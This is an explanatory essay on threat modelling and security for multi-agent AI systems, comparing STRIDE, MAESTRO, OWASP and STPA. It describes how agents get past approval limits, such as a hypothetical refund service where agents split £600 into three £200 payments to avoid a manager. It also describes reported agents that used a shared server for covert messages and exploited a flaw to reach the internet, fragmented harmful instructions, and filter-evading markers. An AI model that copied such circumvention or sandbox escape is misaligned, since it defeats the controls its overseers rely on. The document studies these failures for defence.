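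Xu's simplest example is an attack that spreads through a network in which every machine can infect every other. Suppose defenders clean an infected machine with probability 0.3 per step, and infection crosses each connection with probability 0.02. In the model Xu uses, the attack dies out if each machine has fewer than 0.3/0.02 = 15 neighbours. Two separate offices with ten machines each are safe, because each machine has nine neighbours. If the offices merge their networks, each machine has 19 neighbours and the attack persists.

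### Four ways in which interaction can matter

Nobody can yet apply these theorems directly to groups of AI agents. The proofs require an exact description of each system's possible runs, and no such description covers the effects of the free-form text that agents exchange. Researchers therefore have to test experimentally whether a group's failure comes from interaction between its agents.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, propose a classification for this purpose. It rests on a comparison much like the one in noninterference: remove an interaction and see whether the failure persists. The Hugging Face incident offers a plausible example of each type:

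| Type of effect | Result of removing the interaction | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays about the same. | An agent uses a login that it found exposed online. |
| Amplified by interaction | The failure is still possible, but less likely or less harmful. | Hundreds of agents use a login that one of them found. |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears. | Running agents learn about the scorer from programs that finished agents left behind. |
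| Structurally multi-agent | The comparison no longer makes sense. | Recruiters press other agents to sacrifice their own runs. |

Collusion and vote manipulation also belong in the last row, because a lone agent can't do either. To study them, researchers have to keep the group and change the relation in question, for example by varying how many voters are dishonest. Yang and colleagues also require a security claim to name the property that the failure violates, because a group can change its behaviour without becoming less secure.

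The composition-induced effects they describe include attacks that split a harmful instruction into fragments. Each fragment looks harmless to the agent that receives it, and the harm appears when a later step joins them. One study isolated this effect by testing the fragments separately and together. Splitting an instruction resembles the pad example, though the fragments may reveal more than a random pad does.

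Few evaluations include the comparison that such a claim needs. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that test the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that studied failures a single agent could also have, only six compared the group with a single agent. Of the 36 that studied failures with no single-agent counterpart, 12 made a comparison focused on the relevant relation.

The removal test can also mislead. If agents can reach one another in two ways and a researcher blocks only one, the failure may persist and look inherited. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI's agents built message boards by several methods. Blocking a channel may also cut agents off from information they need for their work, so they may do less harm only because they get less done.

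### The same models in different arrangements

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared groups of agents with a single agent. They used three existing tests of whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user, with 100 requests for browser tasks, 160 for writing code and 44 for operating a desktop computer. They kept the requests and scoring rules fixed and varied how the agents divided the work, which agents could communicate with each other, and what each could remember. This gave 13 arrangements, including the single agent.

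In some arrangements, a planner passed work to one executor, as a general goal, a detailed plan or one step at a time. In others, a planner directed two to four specialists, each with only some of the tools. For example, one browser specialist could only click and another could only fill in forms. The researchers also tested four specialists without a planner, either in a chain, where they worked in a fixed order, or in a mesh, where they passed work to one another freely. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when each agent's memory was private:

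| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Planner and executor, general goal | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Planner and executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Planner and executor, one step at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Planner and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Planner and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Planner and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
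| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

Of the 24 results for groups, 16 are higher than the single agent's, six are lower and two are the same. The largest increases are too big to be due to chance. The desktop figures are less reliable because they come from only 44 tasks, so 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven.

The lower figures are also based on small numbers, so five completed browser tasks instead of ten could be chance. The tasks that agents began but didn't finish provide better evidence. With a detailed plan, the planner and executor took at least one harmful action in seven of the 100 browser tasks, compared with 24 for the single agent. Both setups completed 92.9% of the harmless tasks. Here, dividing the work seems to have made the system safer without reducing its performance. The mesh also completed fewer harmful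 browser tasks than the single agent, but its success on harmless ones fell to 81%.

No arrangement was safest for every kind of task. Four specialists did more harm under a planner than in a chain on browser tasks, but less on coding tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain's order of design, code, review and test made harmful requests look like ordinary specifications. Agents in the chain refused 8.1% of the coding requests at the planning stage, compared with 84.4% for the single agent.

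The researchers' explanation is that each browser specialist sees only a small step, such as a click, and no agent judges the whole task. This can't fully explain the results, because a planner with two specialists still receives the full request, yet refusals at the planning stage fell to 40%, from 75% for the single agent. Having specialists to direct seems to have made the planner less likely to refuse. The cause could be the planner's prompt rather than interaction between agents, which researchers could test by giving it dummy specialists and counting how often it refuses. Letting all agents see the full history didn't help. With four browser specialists, the share of harmful tasks completed went from 31% to 33%.

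The results also depended heavily on the model. With two specialists on browser tasks, the share of harmful tasks completed rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL, but only from 0% to 1% for GPT-5.4. On code, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks in any arrangement with a planner. Better training of individual agents can therefore remove most of the effect in some settings, but not necessarily in others. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of harmful tasks alone and 15.9% when a planner passed a detailed plan to an executor. The study covered only harmful requests from users, so it doesn't show what happens in these arrangements when an agent is hijacked or a monitor is added.

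### Failures that don't need a group

Most of the harm that Hagag and colleagues measured is best described as amplified by the group, since single agents usually completed some of the harmful tasks too. In some cases the group added little. Agents running on Llama 70B completed 36% of the harmful browser tasks in a mesh, but that figure alone would overstate the group's effect, because a single Llama agent completed 27% and a chain of four completed 26%.

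A group can also have more incidents simply because it has more members. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of deleting a file it shouldn't, and none of them can affect another, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. None of the increase from 1% to 63% is emergent, so the fair comparison for a group of 100 agents is with 100 agents working separately, rather than with one agent.

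## What threat-modelling frameworks assume and where agents depart from it

Researchers can remove an interaction and compare the results only once a system is running. Security teams usually want to find problems earlier, so they build a threat model from the design. The best-known method is STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended it to all of Microsoft's product teams, and people who design threat-modelling methods for AI agents still tend to start from it.

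### A refund service under STRIDE

Suppose an online shop uses three AI agents to handle refunds. The intake agent turns a customer's message into a claim. The review agent looks up the order and any notes on similar past claims, then approves an amount. The payment agent tells the bank to pay that amount and adds a note to the order records. Any payment above £200 needs a manager's approval first.

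Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, set out the usual procedure in 2006. The analyst starts with a data flow diagram, which shows processes (running programs), data stores, the data flows between them, and interactors, meaning people and systems outside the design. The analyst then marks trust boundaries, lines where someone must check data or requests before relying on them. In this diagram of the refund service, the numbers mark data flows and the columns of colons are trust boundaries:

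```
customer --1--:--> intake --2--> review --3--:--> payment --4--:--> bank
              :                     ^        :       |         :
              :                     5        :       6         :
              :                     |        :       |         :
              :               order records <:-------+         :
```

The trust boundary on the left separates the shop from its customers, whose messages could contain anything. The other two enclose the payment agent, because only it can move money. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes trust boundaries as places where the two sides have different privileges.

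The analyst now looks for each kind of threat:

| Category | Property at risk | Example in the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief claims a refund in another customer's name. |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the amount between the review agent and the payment agent. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having made a claim, and the shop has no record of it. |
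| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone reads customers' addresses in the order records. |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of fake claims keep the intake agent busy. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer's message contains hidden instructions that make the agents approve a refund. |

The last example is a prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to process. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote long before anyone faced this problem, but under elevation of privilege they listed a similar one, in which a trusted program runs untrusted data as code.

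In Hernan and colleagues' chart, only processes get all six checks. Data stores and data flows get three (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), and interactors get two (spoofing and repudiation). The refund service has three processes, one store, six flows and two interactors, which makes 18 + 3 + 18 + 4 = 43 checks. If a threat is real, the analyst chooses a defence, such as encryption or access control against information disclosure. According to Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), the analyst continues until every category for every element has an answer.

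### A failure that passes every check

Suppose the service passes all 43 checks. A £600 refund then waits two days for a manager, and the payment agent adds a note to the order saying that refunds of up to £200 go through immediately. The review agent, which has instructions to settle claims quickly, finds this note when it looks up similar claims. It approves the next £600 claim as three refunds of £200, so no manager sees it.

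Nobody here gave a false identity, changed data without permission or sent a malicious message. The payment agent can't choose amounts, and the review agent can't see which payments have to wait, so neither could have learned and acted on this alone. The behaviour is emergent, and it breaks the shop's rule about managers.

An analyst who thought of this failure could file it under STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" category, because the agents gain a power that the shop meant only managers to have. But none of the 43 checks would lead an analyst to think of it.

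### How the number of checks grows

Ten agents that can all message one another have 10 × 9 = 90 directed channels. Applying all six categories to each channel would take 540 checks. Applying only the chart's three categories for flows takes 270, plus 60 for the agents themselves. That is a lot of work but not unusual. Shostack reported in 2008 that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, and this one has 100, counting both channels and agents.

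These totals leave out anything that several agents do together. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. If the order of messages also matters, there are more than 1.1 million loops by which an effect can pass through some of the agents and return to where it started, too many for anyone to check individually.

Hernan and colleagues allow analysts to simplify a diagram by merging similar elements that use the same technology and lie within the same trust boundary, which can hide the problem. Ten copies of one agent would become a single process with six checks, and all 90 channels between them would disappear from the diagram.

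### A fixed diagram and stable roles

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines the activity as analysing "representations of a system", so the result depends on how well those representations match the system that eventually runs. Hernan and colleagues say that getting the diagram right is the key to getting the threat model right, and they tell analysts to include every file that a program touches.

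Agents can create connections that aren't in the system's diagram. For example, OpenAI's isolated agents used folder names on a software server to leave each other messages. In the refund service, the diagram has no arrow from the payment agent back to the review agent, but the note reaches the review agent through flows 6 and 5.

An analyst could find this path by treating anything that one agent can write and another can read as a channel between them. This would have covered OpenAI's server, but it works only for shared resources that the analyst knows about. Shostack's 2008 list of open problems included checking whether a diagram shows every important link in a program's code. With agents, the link may not even be in the code, because an agent chooses where to write while it is running.

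The chart also assumes that every element keeps the same role. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security company Bishop Fox, argues that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. One part of a system may rightly trust the agent as an insider while another should treat it as a possibly malicious outsider. The review agent is a process, but if it remembers past claims, it is also a store of customers' data.

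This assumption is easier to repair. A process already gets all six checks, so extra roles add few new categories and mainly change where the boundaries go. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations now start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. On the diagram, that means drawing a boundary around each agent. Every flow in the refund service would then cross a boundary, and the boundaries would no longer help the analyst decide where to look first. Hernan and colleagues used boundaries to set such priorities, giving more attention to data arriving over the internet than to data moving inside a server.

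### Harm that starts with an adversary

Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system, which includes accidents. They defined an attack more narrowly, as an action by a malicious intruder, but used the term more loosely when they wrote of administrators whose attacks on their own systems are mostly unintentional.

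The procedures that followed are mostly about attackers. Hernan and colleagues told analysts to think like all attackers at once. A recent playbook for AI agents also focuses on attackers. One phase in *06 - MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* is to identify possible adversaries, their abilities and their motives. The form for recording a threat in *07 - Templates* has a field for what the attacker needs.

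An analyst would have nothing to write in that field for the split refunds. Treating the agents as insiders helps only a little, because an analyst imagining a malicious payment agent will probably think of theft rather than a helpful note about avoiding delays.

Removing the attacker from the forms is easy, and the 1999 definition already permits it, but analysts then have many more failures to consider. They also lose a reason to take rare flaws seriously. Hernan and colleagues explain that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in ordinary use still matters if an attacker can create the conditions for it. Without an attacker, an analyst could often ignore such a flaw, but this becomes unsafe when the agents themselves search persistently for ways around an obstacle, as OpenAI's did.

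### Threats listed in advance, one element at a time

STRIDE's six categories are broad enough to hold almost any harm, and some harms fit several. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes that the classification isn't rigorous. For example, an attacker who gains extra privileges can then tamper with data. Analysts rely on experience to identify specific threats. Hernan and colleagues recommend threat trees, which are diagrams of known attacks that analysts extend as people discover new ones. Shostack says the chart of checks for each element came from an analysis of reported vulnerabilities, and does not claim that it applies universally.

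A group of agents can reach a bad result in too many ways to list, and some depend on conventions that the agents haven't invented yet. The list of bad results is much shorter. *MATRA* (2026), a threat-modelling method for AI agents, starts with the possible damage to each asset and only then examines how it could happen. For the shop, one bad result would be "more than £200 goes out on one claim without a manager's approval". This covers split refunds, forged approvals and methods that nobody has thought of. Hazard analysis, which engineers use for aircraft and other dangerous systems, also starts from unacceptable results. However, MATRA's second step relies on attack trees for known threats, so its estimate of how likely damage is could miss new ones.

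Checking one element at a time causes a different problem, because secure components can combine into an insecure system. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link, but this doesn't imply that a system with strong links is secure. Hernan and colleagues at Microsoft admitted that they couldn't show that components individually immune to spoofing remain immune once connected, and said that threats frequently appear only when people join systems together. The gap is therefore at least twenty years old and isn't specific to AI.

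Analysts can partly fix this by following paths instead of checking individual elements. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes scenarios that run from data through an agent's reasoning and tools to other agents, because STRIDE tends to miss attacks with several steps. In the refund service, looking for loops would be enough. The only loop runs through flows 3, 6 and 5, and it is the path by which the note changes what the payment agent later receives. Ten fully connected agents have too many loops for this approach, so the fix depends on designers allowing few connections.

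Looking at the whole system also raises a practical objection. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, writes that some practitioners are so worried about "compositional threats" that they study larger and larger systems. They then have less influence over those systems and can act on a smaller share of what they find. This is a fair warning about how teams spend their time, but it doesn't make threats between components less likely.

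### Likelihoods drawn from past cases

STRIDE doesn't require probabilities, but teams with many threats need some way to rank them. The form in *07 - Templates* offers four levels, from "unlikely" to "very likely". DREAD, an earlier scoring scheme at Microsoft, used numbers. Shostack criticised it for not defining its scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation.

Past cases are a poor guide to agents because a new model can behave very differently from the one it replaces. Hagag and colleagues saw large differences in behaviour between models in the same arrangement of agents, so a likelihood estimated from last year's incidents could be badly wrong after a model upgrade.

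Combining likelihoods as if agents' mistakes were independent adds another error. Suppose a wrong refund goes out only if two agents both make a mistake, and each is wrong about 1% of claims. An analyst who multiplies the two rates would expect a wrong refund on one claim in 10,000, which is correct if the mistakes are independent. But if both agents run on the same model and are always wrong about the same claims, it happens on one in 100, a hundred times as often as the analyst estimated.

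A team can replace guesses about likelihood with rates measured in repeated trials, although trials give a rate only for events that someone checks for. It can also ignore likelihood and rank threats by potential damage alone. That makes sense for a few severe outcomes, but it would leave most teams with too many threats of equal rank.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, presented a framework for agents called MAESTRO. He argues that older frameworks struggle with agents that act unpredictably, collude or exploit one another. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each:

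| Layer | What it covers | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model inside an agent | Someone steals a copy of the model. |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and documents | False data distorts an agent's decisions. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A software library contains malicious code. |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines that agents run on | An intruder moves from one part of the system to another. |
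| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and monitoring | An attacker feeds false data to the monitors. |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to all other layers | An attacker takes over an agent that guards the system. |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents dealing with users and other applications | An attacker impersonates a legitimate agent. |

After working through these lists, the analyst looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a machine in layer 4, adds false data to a store in layer 2, and so corrupts the next version of the model in layer 1. The analyst then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences and monitors the running system.

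The layers help analysts find threats they might miss with STRIDE alone. Bishop Fox applies them to an agent that books business flights. A document from an airline could mislead the agent into treating that airline as the company's preferred carrier, and a reply from a booking site could contain an instruction to skip the approval step. The layers aren't sharply separate, though. Bishop Fox's article places an agent's excessive permissions in layer 6 in one passage and layer 4 in another.

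MAESTRO does less to correct the assumptions behind STRIDE. Huang criticises two older frameworks for failing to cover emergent behaviour, but none of the roughly fifty threats in his own seven lists is about it. Nearly all of them involve an attacker or a compromised component. For a basic multi-agent system, he names two threats, attacks on the messages between agents and attacks on their identities. The split refunds involve neither. The closest entry is a misaligned goal that spreads from one agent to others, but he attributes it to poisoned data.

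Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026) describes a tool that automates the analysis by applying MAESTRO's classification as software is tested and released, because written threat models go out of date so quickly. This can reveal that an update gave an agent a new tool or permission, but not that agents developed a habit between updates, because the code stays the same.

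### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and official frameworks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guides, has its own list of threats to agents. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies this list to systems with several agents. The playbook mentioned above builds on the guide and combines it with MAESTRO.

The playbook treats interaction mainly as something that makes other threats worse. *05 - Agentic Risk Factors* lists unpredictability, autonomy and communication between agents as factors that amplify threats but are "not threats themselves". In the terms of Yang and colleagues' classification, this fits failures that interaction amplifies but not failures that it creates. The introduction, *00 - Overview*, does mention coordination failures, such as agents that wait for each other forever, and counts them as security vulnerabilities when an adversary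 can influence the timing.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a list of ten main risks for applications that use agents, including false messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes cascading failures as errors in one agent that spread to others, and rogue agents as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while seeming legitimate. Neither requires an outside attacker, which is an improvement. But both begin with one faulty agent, whereas the note about small refunds was accurate and the review agent was following its instruction to work quickly. OWASP says the risks reflect the experience of the first organisations to use agents, so this list is also based on past cases.

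MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Shostack (2026) points out in *PHANTOM-B* that most of its tactics overlap with those in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS is useful for checking whether a known attack would work on a new system. Because its entries describe what attackers do, it has no obvious place for harm that nobody intended.

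Official frameworks are more general. *00 - Overview* relates MAESTRO to two of them. The European Union's AI Act requires risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, and a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Neither lists what a group of agents might do. An organisation can follow both and still miss the split refunds if its method for finding threats would miss them.

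### Seventeen proposed additions

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compared OWASP's guide with research on the security of multi-agent systems. They propose 17 further classes of threat and judge that the guide doesn't cover ten of them and covers the other seven only partly. Six of the 17 show the range:

| Proposed class | In OWASP's guide? | Example scenario |
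|---|---|---|
| Exploits that combine different agents | No | An attacker splits a task between a model with safeguards and one without, and neither model's safeguards detect the harmful result. |
| Emergent covert coordination | No | Two agents develop a shared marker that gets text past a content filter. |
| Unsafe delegation | No | An agent that should only check work inherits permission to carry out tasks. |
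| Distortion by security monitoring | No | A filter removes details from a request, and a database returns the wrong data or sensitive data. |
| Drifting goals | Partly | An agent changes a plan it was meant to pass on, and the final action no longer serves the original goal. |
| Emergent collusion | Partly | A checking agent accepts everything, to keep the team's success rate high. |

Several of these scenarios can occur without an attacker. A defence causes the fourth, and this matters because filters are a common defence against the threats in other lists.

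The count of ten comes from reading the guide, not from observing people who use it. An analyst using STRIDE might well find unsafe delegation, which is a plain case of elevation of privilege. Some of the other proposed classes can arise without a group of agents. For instance, a single agent can satisfy a scoring rule without doing the task. The scenarios are illustrations rather than records of incidents.

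Still, the list included covert coordination roughly a year before OpenAI's agents built their message board, although those agents mostly used the board to get help, not to get past a content filter. People can therefore anticipate some kinds of group behaviour, at least roughly. The split refunds show the limit of this. Covert coordination is probably the closest of the 17 classes, but the payment agent wrote its note in plain language where any employee could read it.

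### Does it help to list "emergent behaviour"?

Some threat lists include emergent behaviour. Snyk, which sells security software, gives it as an example in its account of MAESTRO and defines it as unintended, potentially harmful consequences of complex interactions between agents.

The definition is accurate, but an analyst can't do much with it. One threat in Kohnfelder and Garg's list is that someone changes data as it travels over a network that doesn't protect its integrity. An analyst can check a connection for that protection and record whether it is there. "Emergent behaviour", by contrast, doesn't specify a component to examine or a protection that might be missing, and no single observation would show that the threat is absent.

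Entries are more useful when they are more specific, and a sufficiently detailed entry doesn't need the word "emergent". From the scenario about a shared marker, a reviewer knows to search for odd strings that keep appearing in text the filter lets through. For the refund service, a useful entry would identify the agents (review and payment), the channel (notes in the order records), the result to prevent (more than £200 refunded on one claim without a manager's approval) and a sign of it (several refunds on one order within a day).

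A team can still use the general entry as a reminder to test its agents together. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt recommend long simulations with complete logs, and suggest measuring the length of interaction chains and the number of agents involved in a single event. In an informal version, analysts watch the agents for 100 steps and see whether anything odd happens. This takes little effort and can catch common behaviour, but if a behaviour starts on average once in 10,000 steps, a 100-step test has only about a 1% chance of showing it.

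### What the older methods do well

Much of the criticism of threat modelling concerns particular diagrams and lists, which aren't essential to it. Shostack reduces threat modelling to four questions: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good job? Answering them doesn't require a data flow diagram, an attacker or a list of categories. His company's Shostack + Friends Blog argues that the questions therefore work equally well for a website or an AI model.

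That seems right, but the questions assume little partly because the people answering them have to do the hard work. Emergence makes "What can go wrong?" harder to answer, and a shop that asked it might not think of split refunds. Shostack also prefers "working on" to "building", so that teams concentrate on the part they are changing. This keeps the task manageable, but it makes threats that arise between parts easier to miss unless the teams also work together, as he hopes they will.

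Shostack's own tool for language models, PHANTOM-B, doesn't fill this gap. It is a set of eight prompts for finding threats, including prompt injection, false statements by the model and over-reliance on it. He designed it for a narrow purpose, and none of the prompts concerns agents that affect one another. He holds that data flow diagrams need no extension for language models. The refund diagram supports this, since ordinary arrows were enough to show the loop.

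Bishop Fox concludes that AI breaks the idea of fixed roles but not STRIDE itself. In its simplest example, an agent only passes requests to a company database, and replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. So STRIDE works well when an agent has little freedom. But all the article's examples involve a single booking agent, so they don't show whether STRIDE is enough for a group of agents.

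STRIDE also has a record of finding real flaws. Hernan and colleagues say it revealed a design problem in nearly every case, and Microsoft's 2012 account reports insecure designs in every customer project. Both claims come from people who use and promote the method, and neither counts the flaws it missed.

STRIDE is good at finding some of the kinds of flaws behind the OpenAI incident. The software server was a data store that agents in separate sandboxes could all read from and write to. Checking it for tampering and information disclosure would have led reviewers to ask why an agent in one sandbox could see what another had left there. Checking for repudiation would have led them to question the shared login, which makes it harder to tell which agent did what.

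## Securing systems whose behaviour cannot be listed in advance

The shop in the refund example could not have listed every note that one agent might leave for another. But it could have decided beforehand which payments it would never allow, prevented the agents from making them, tested the agents together before launch, and monitored the totals afterwards. These measures don't require a list of behaviours, though each relies on other knowledge and fails when that knowledge is wrong.

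### Starting from the losses

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed it, treats safety as an emergent property that depends on how a system's parts interact. The *STPA Handbook* contrasts this with the traditional approach of examining each component in isolation. In Leveson's account, an accident can happen without a broken part if controls fail to keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI, that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly.

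An analyst using STPA takes four steps:

1. State the unacceptable losses, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Reverse each hazard to get a constraint.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Look for loss scenarios, the possible causes of each unsafe command.

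William Young and Leveson extended the method to security in papers published in 2013 and 2014. Their version, STPA-Sec, keeps the same steps but adds deliberate actions to the causes in step 4. Analysts therefore don't consider an attacker until that step, as one possible cause of an unsafe command, whereas most threat models start with an attacker.

For the refund service, the loss is money that the shop pays out without owing it. The hazard is that payments on one claim exceed £200 in total without a manager's approval, and the constraint is that they must not. The most important command is the payment agent's instruction to the bank. It can be unsafe in four ways:

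| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent pays £200 on a claim that has already received £200, and no manager has approved it. |
| Not given when needed | The agent doesn't pay a refund that a manager has approved. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays £600 before the manager has answered. |
| Continued too long or stopped too soon | The agent keeps paying instalments after the refund is complete, or stops after the first. |

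The first row covers the split refunds that passed all 43 checks under STRIDE. In step 4, the analyst considers why the payment agent might give this command. One possible reason is that it compares each payment with the limit but keeps no total for the claim. She can find this flaw without imagining the note in the order records or the review agent's hurry. Keeping a total would fix this flaw and also stop splits caused by a software error or a dishonest employee.

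This works only because of how she worded the hazard. If she had written "a payment above £200 goes out without approval", three payments of £200 would break no rule. Her wording avoids that problem, but it still doesn't cover someone who opens three claims for one order. A short list of losses and hazards can still be wrong, and Young and Leveson accept that nobody can prove such an analysis complete.

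### STPA applied to AI

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies the method to software built on machine learning. One command it examines is a change that data scientists make to a language model. It uses a finer checklist of six faults: a command may be missing, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, continued too long or stopped too early.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is sensible but harder to enforce than the shop's limit on payments, because a program can add up payments but nobody has a complete measure of what a model can do.

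STPA can also take a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same rate, ten agents that can each command the other nine would produce 360 unsafe control actions and 1,440 scenarios. Young and Leveson say that STPA seems to take less effort than older methods of hazard analysis and finds more. That may be true even if STPA is laborious, since the older methods are too, but Young and Leveson develop and promote STPA.

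Language models can do part of a hazard analysis, but the tools that use them then need analysing too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model, reports emailed with known errors, and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* makes the more basic criticism that STPA-Sec neglects problems that threaten security but not safety, such as breaches of confidentiality. STPA-Sec is likely to miss these because its control structure shows commands and feedback, and information can leak through other messages. In the earlier example of a secret message and a random pad, no component gives an unsafe command. The paper proposes tracing the flow of data as well, so a shop that wants to protect its customers' addresses still needs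 something like STRIDE's data flow diagram.

### Limits that hold whatever the agents choose

STPA produces constraints, and someone still has to enforce them. If the shop writes the £200 limit into the agents' instructions, it depends on the agents to follow it. The alternative is a small ordinary program, a gateway, that holds the login for the bank and keeps a running total T for each claim. When an agent requests a payment of x, the gateway makes it only if

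T + x ≤ 200

or if a manager has approved it. T starts at zero, and no unapproved payment can take it above 200. This is true for every possible sequence of requests, so nobody has to predict which requests the agents will make, or why. The guarantee also survives composition, because it is a rule about the gateway's own actions that one can check on each run separately.

Yang and colleagues use "authority" to mean what agents have the power to do, including their login details, budgets and right to delegate. The harm that a misled agent can do depends on the authority that others can reach through it. Limiting the resource is therefore safer than limiting each agent. If each agent can spend £200 and one agent can start 49 others, together they can spend £10,000, whereas a cap on the account limits the total however many agents there are.

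The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the environment. The argument about T assumes, without showing, that the gateway is the only way to reach the bank, that approvals really come from a manager, and that the gateway handles one request at a time. If the gateway checked two payments of £200 at the same moment, before adding either to the total, it would allow both.

OpenAI's isolated agents shared a package server that looked harmless. Their isolation would have held if the server had only supplied packages, but that assumption was false. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reports that the server also let the agents leave messages and had a previously unknown flaw, which they used to reach the internet.

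*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) treats the environment as the main place to limit damage, by passing agents' actions through a layer that restricts their effects. It also warns that an agent trained where mistakes have no lasting consequences may learn aggressive trial and error, and continue it where mistakes are permanent. An agent can therefore strain the limits that contain it, which is a reason to test the limits as well as the agent.

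*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* extends the idea from what agents can do to what they stand to gain. A mean field game is a mathematical model of a very large group in which each member responds to the average behaviour of the rest. In the paper's model of the July attack, no agent ever attacks if one variable of the environment is set to a particular value. This holds for all values of the four parameters that describe the agents, including their rate of discovery and the weight they give to collective benefit.

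That result is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the agents are like, but it applies only to agents that respond to incentives as the model assumes. The real agents were trying to defeat a check that apparently didn't exist. Changing the actual incentives would not have helped unless the agents' beliefs about them had also changed, whereas the gateway doesn't depend on those beliefs.

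Limits also make the system less useful. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 claims a day. A cap of £200 per claim still allows up to £200,000 a day in wrong refunds. An extra cap of £20,000 a day would cut the worst case by 90%, but if genuine refunds average £30, the shop owes its customers £30,000 a day, and a third of that would have to wait for a manager's approval. A stricter limit means either slower refunds or more work for people, who may start to approve requests without reading them.

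### Running the whole system

One can derive weakly emergent behaviour only by simulation, so the natural test is to run the whole system before anyone depends on it. To measure the rate of failure, the tester needs a definition of failure, a realistic stand-in for the bank and the customers, and copies of the agents with the same models, prompts, tools and memories.

Such tests can reveal things that tests of single agents would not. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), small groups of agents decided repeatedly whether to use a shared resource with limited capacity. If four agents share a resource with room for two, and each decides by tossing a fair coin, more than two will ask for it 31.25% of the time. Across 43 experiments, groups running on small models overloaded the resource 53.8% of the time, and groups running on large models did so 72.5% of the time. According to the paper,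 model size wasn't the only difference between the runs, but the results still don't support choosing the most capable model for each agent in the expectation of a safer group.

A test without any failures is harder to interpret. Let p be the probability of failure in one run. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

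(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After 300 independent runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The bound is roughly 3/n for n clean runs, so reducing it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Runs that share a memory or a server are not independent, so 300 of them may provide much weaker evidence. Running a ten-agent group 300 times gives 300 results, not 3,000, because each run tests the group as a whole.

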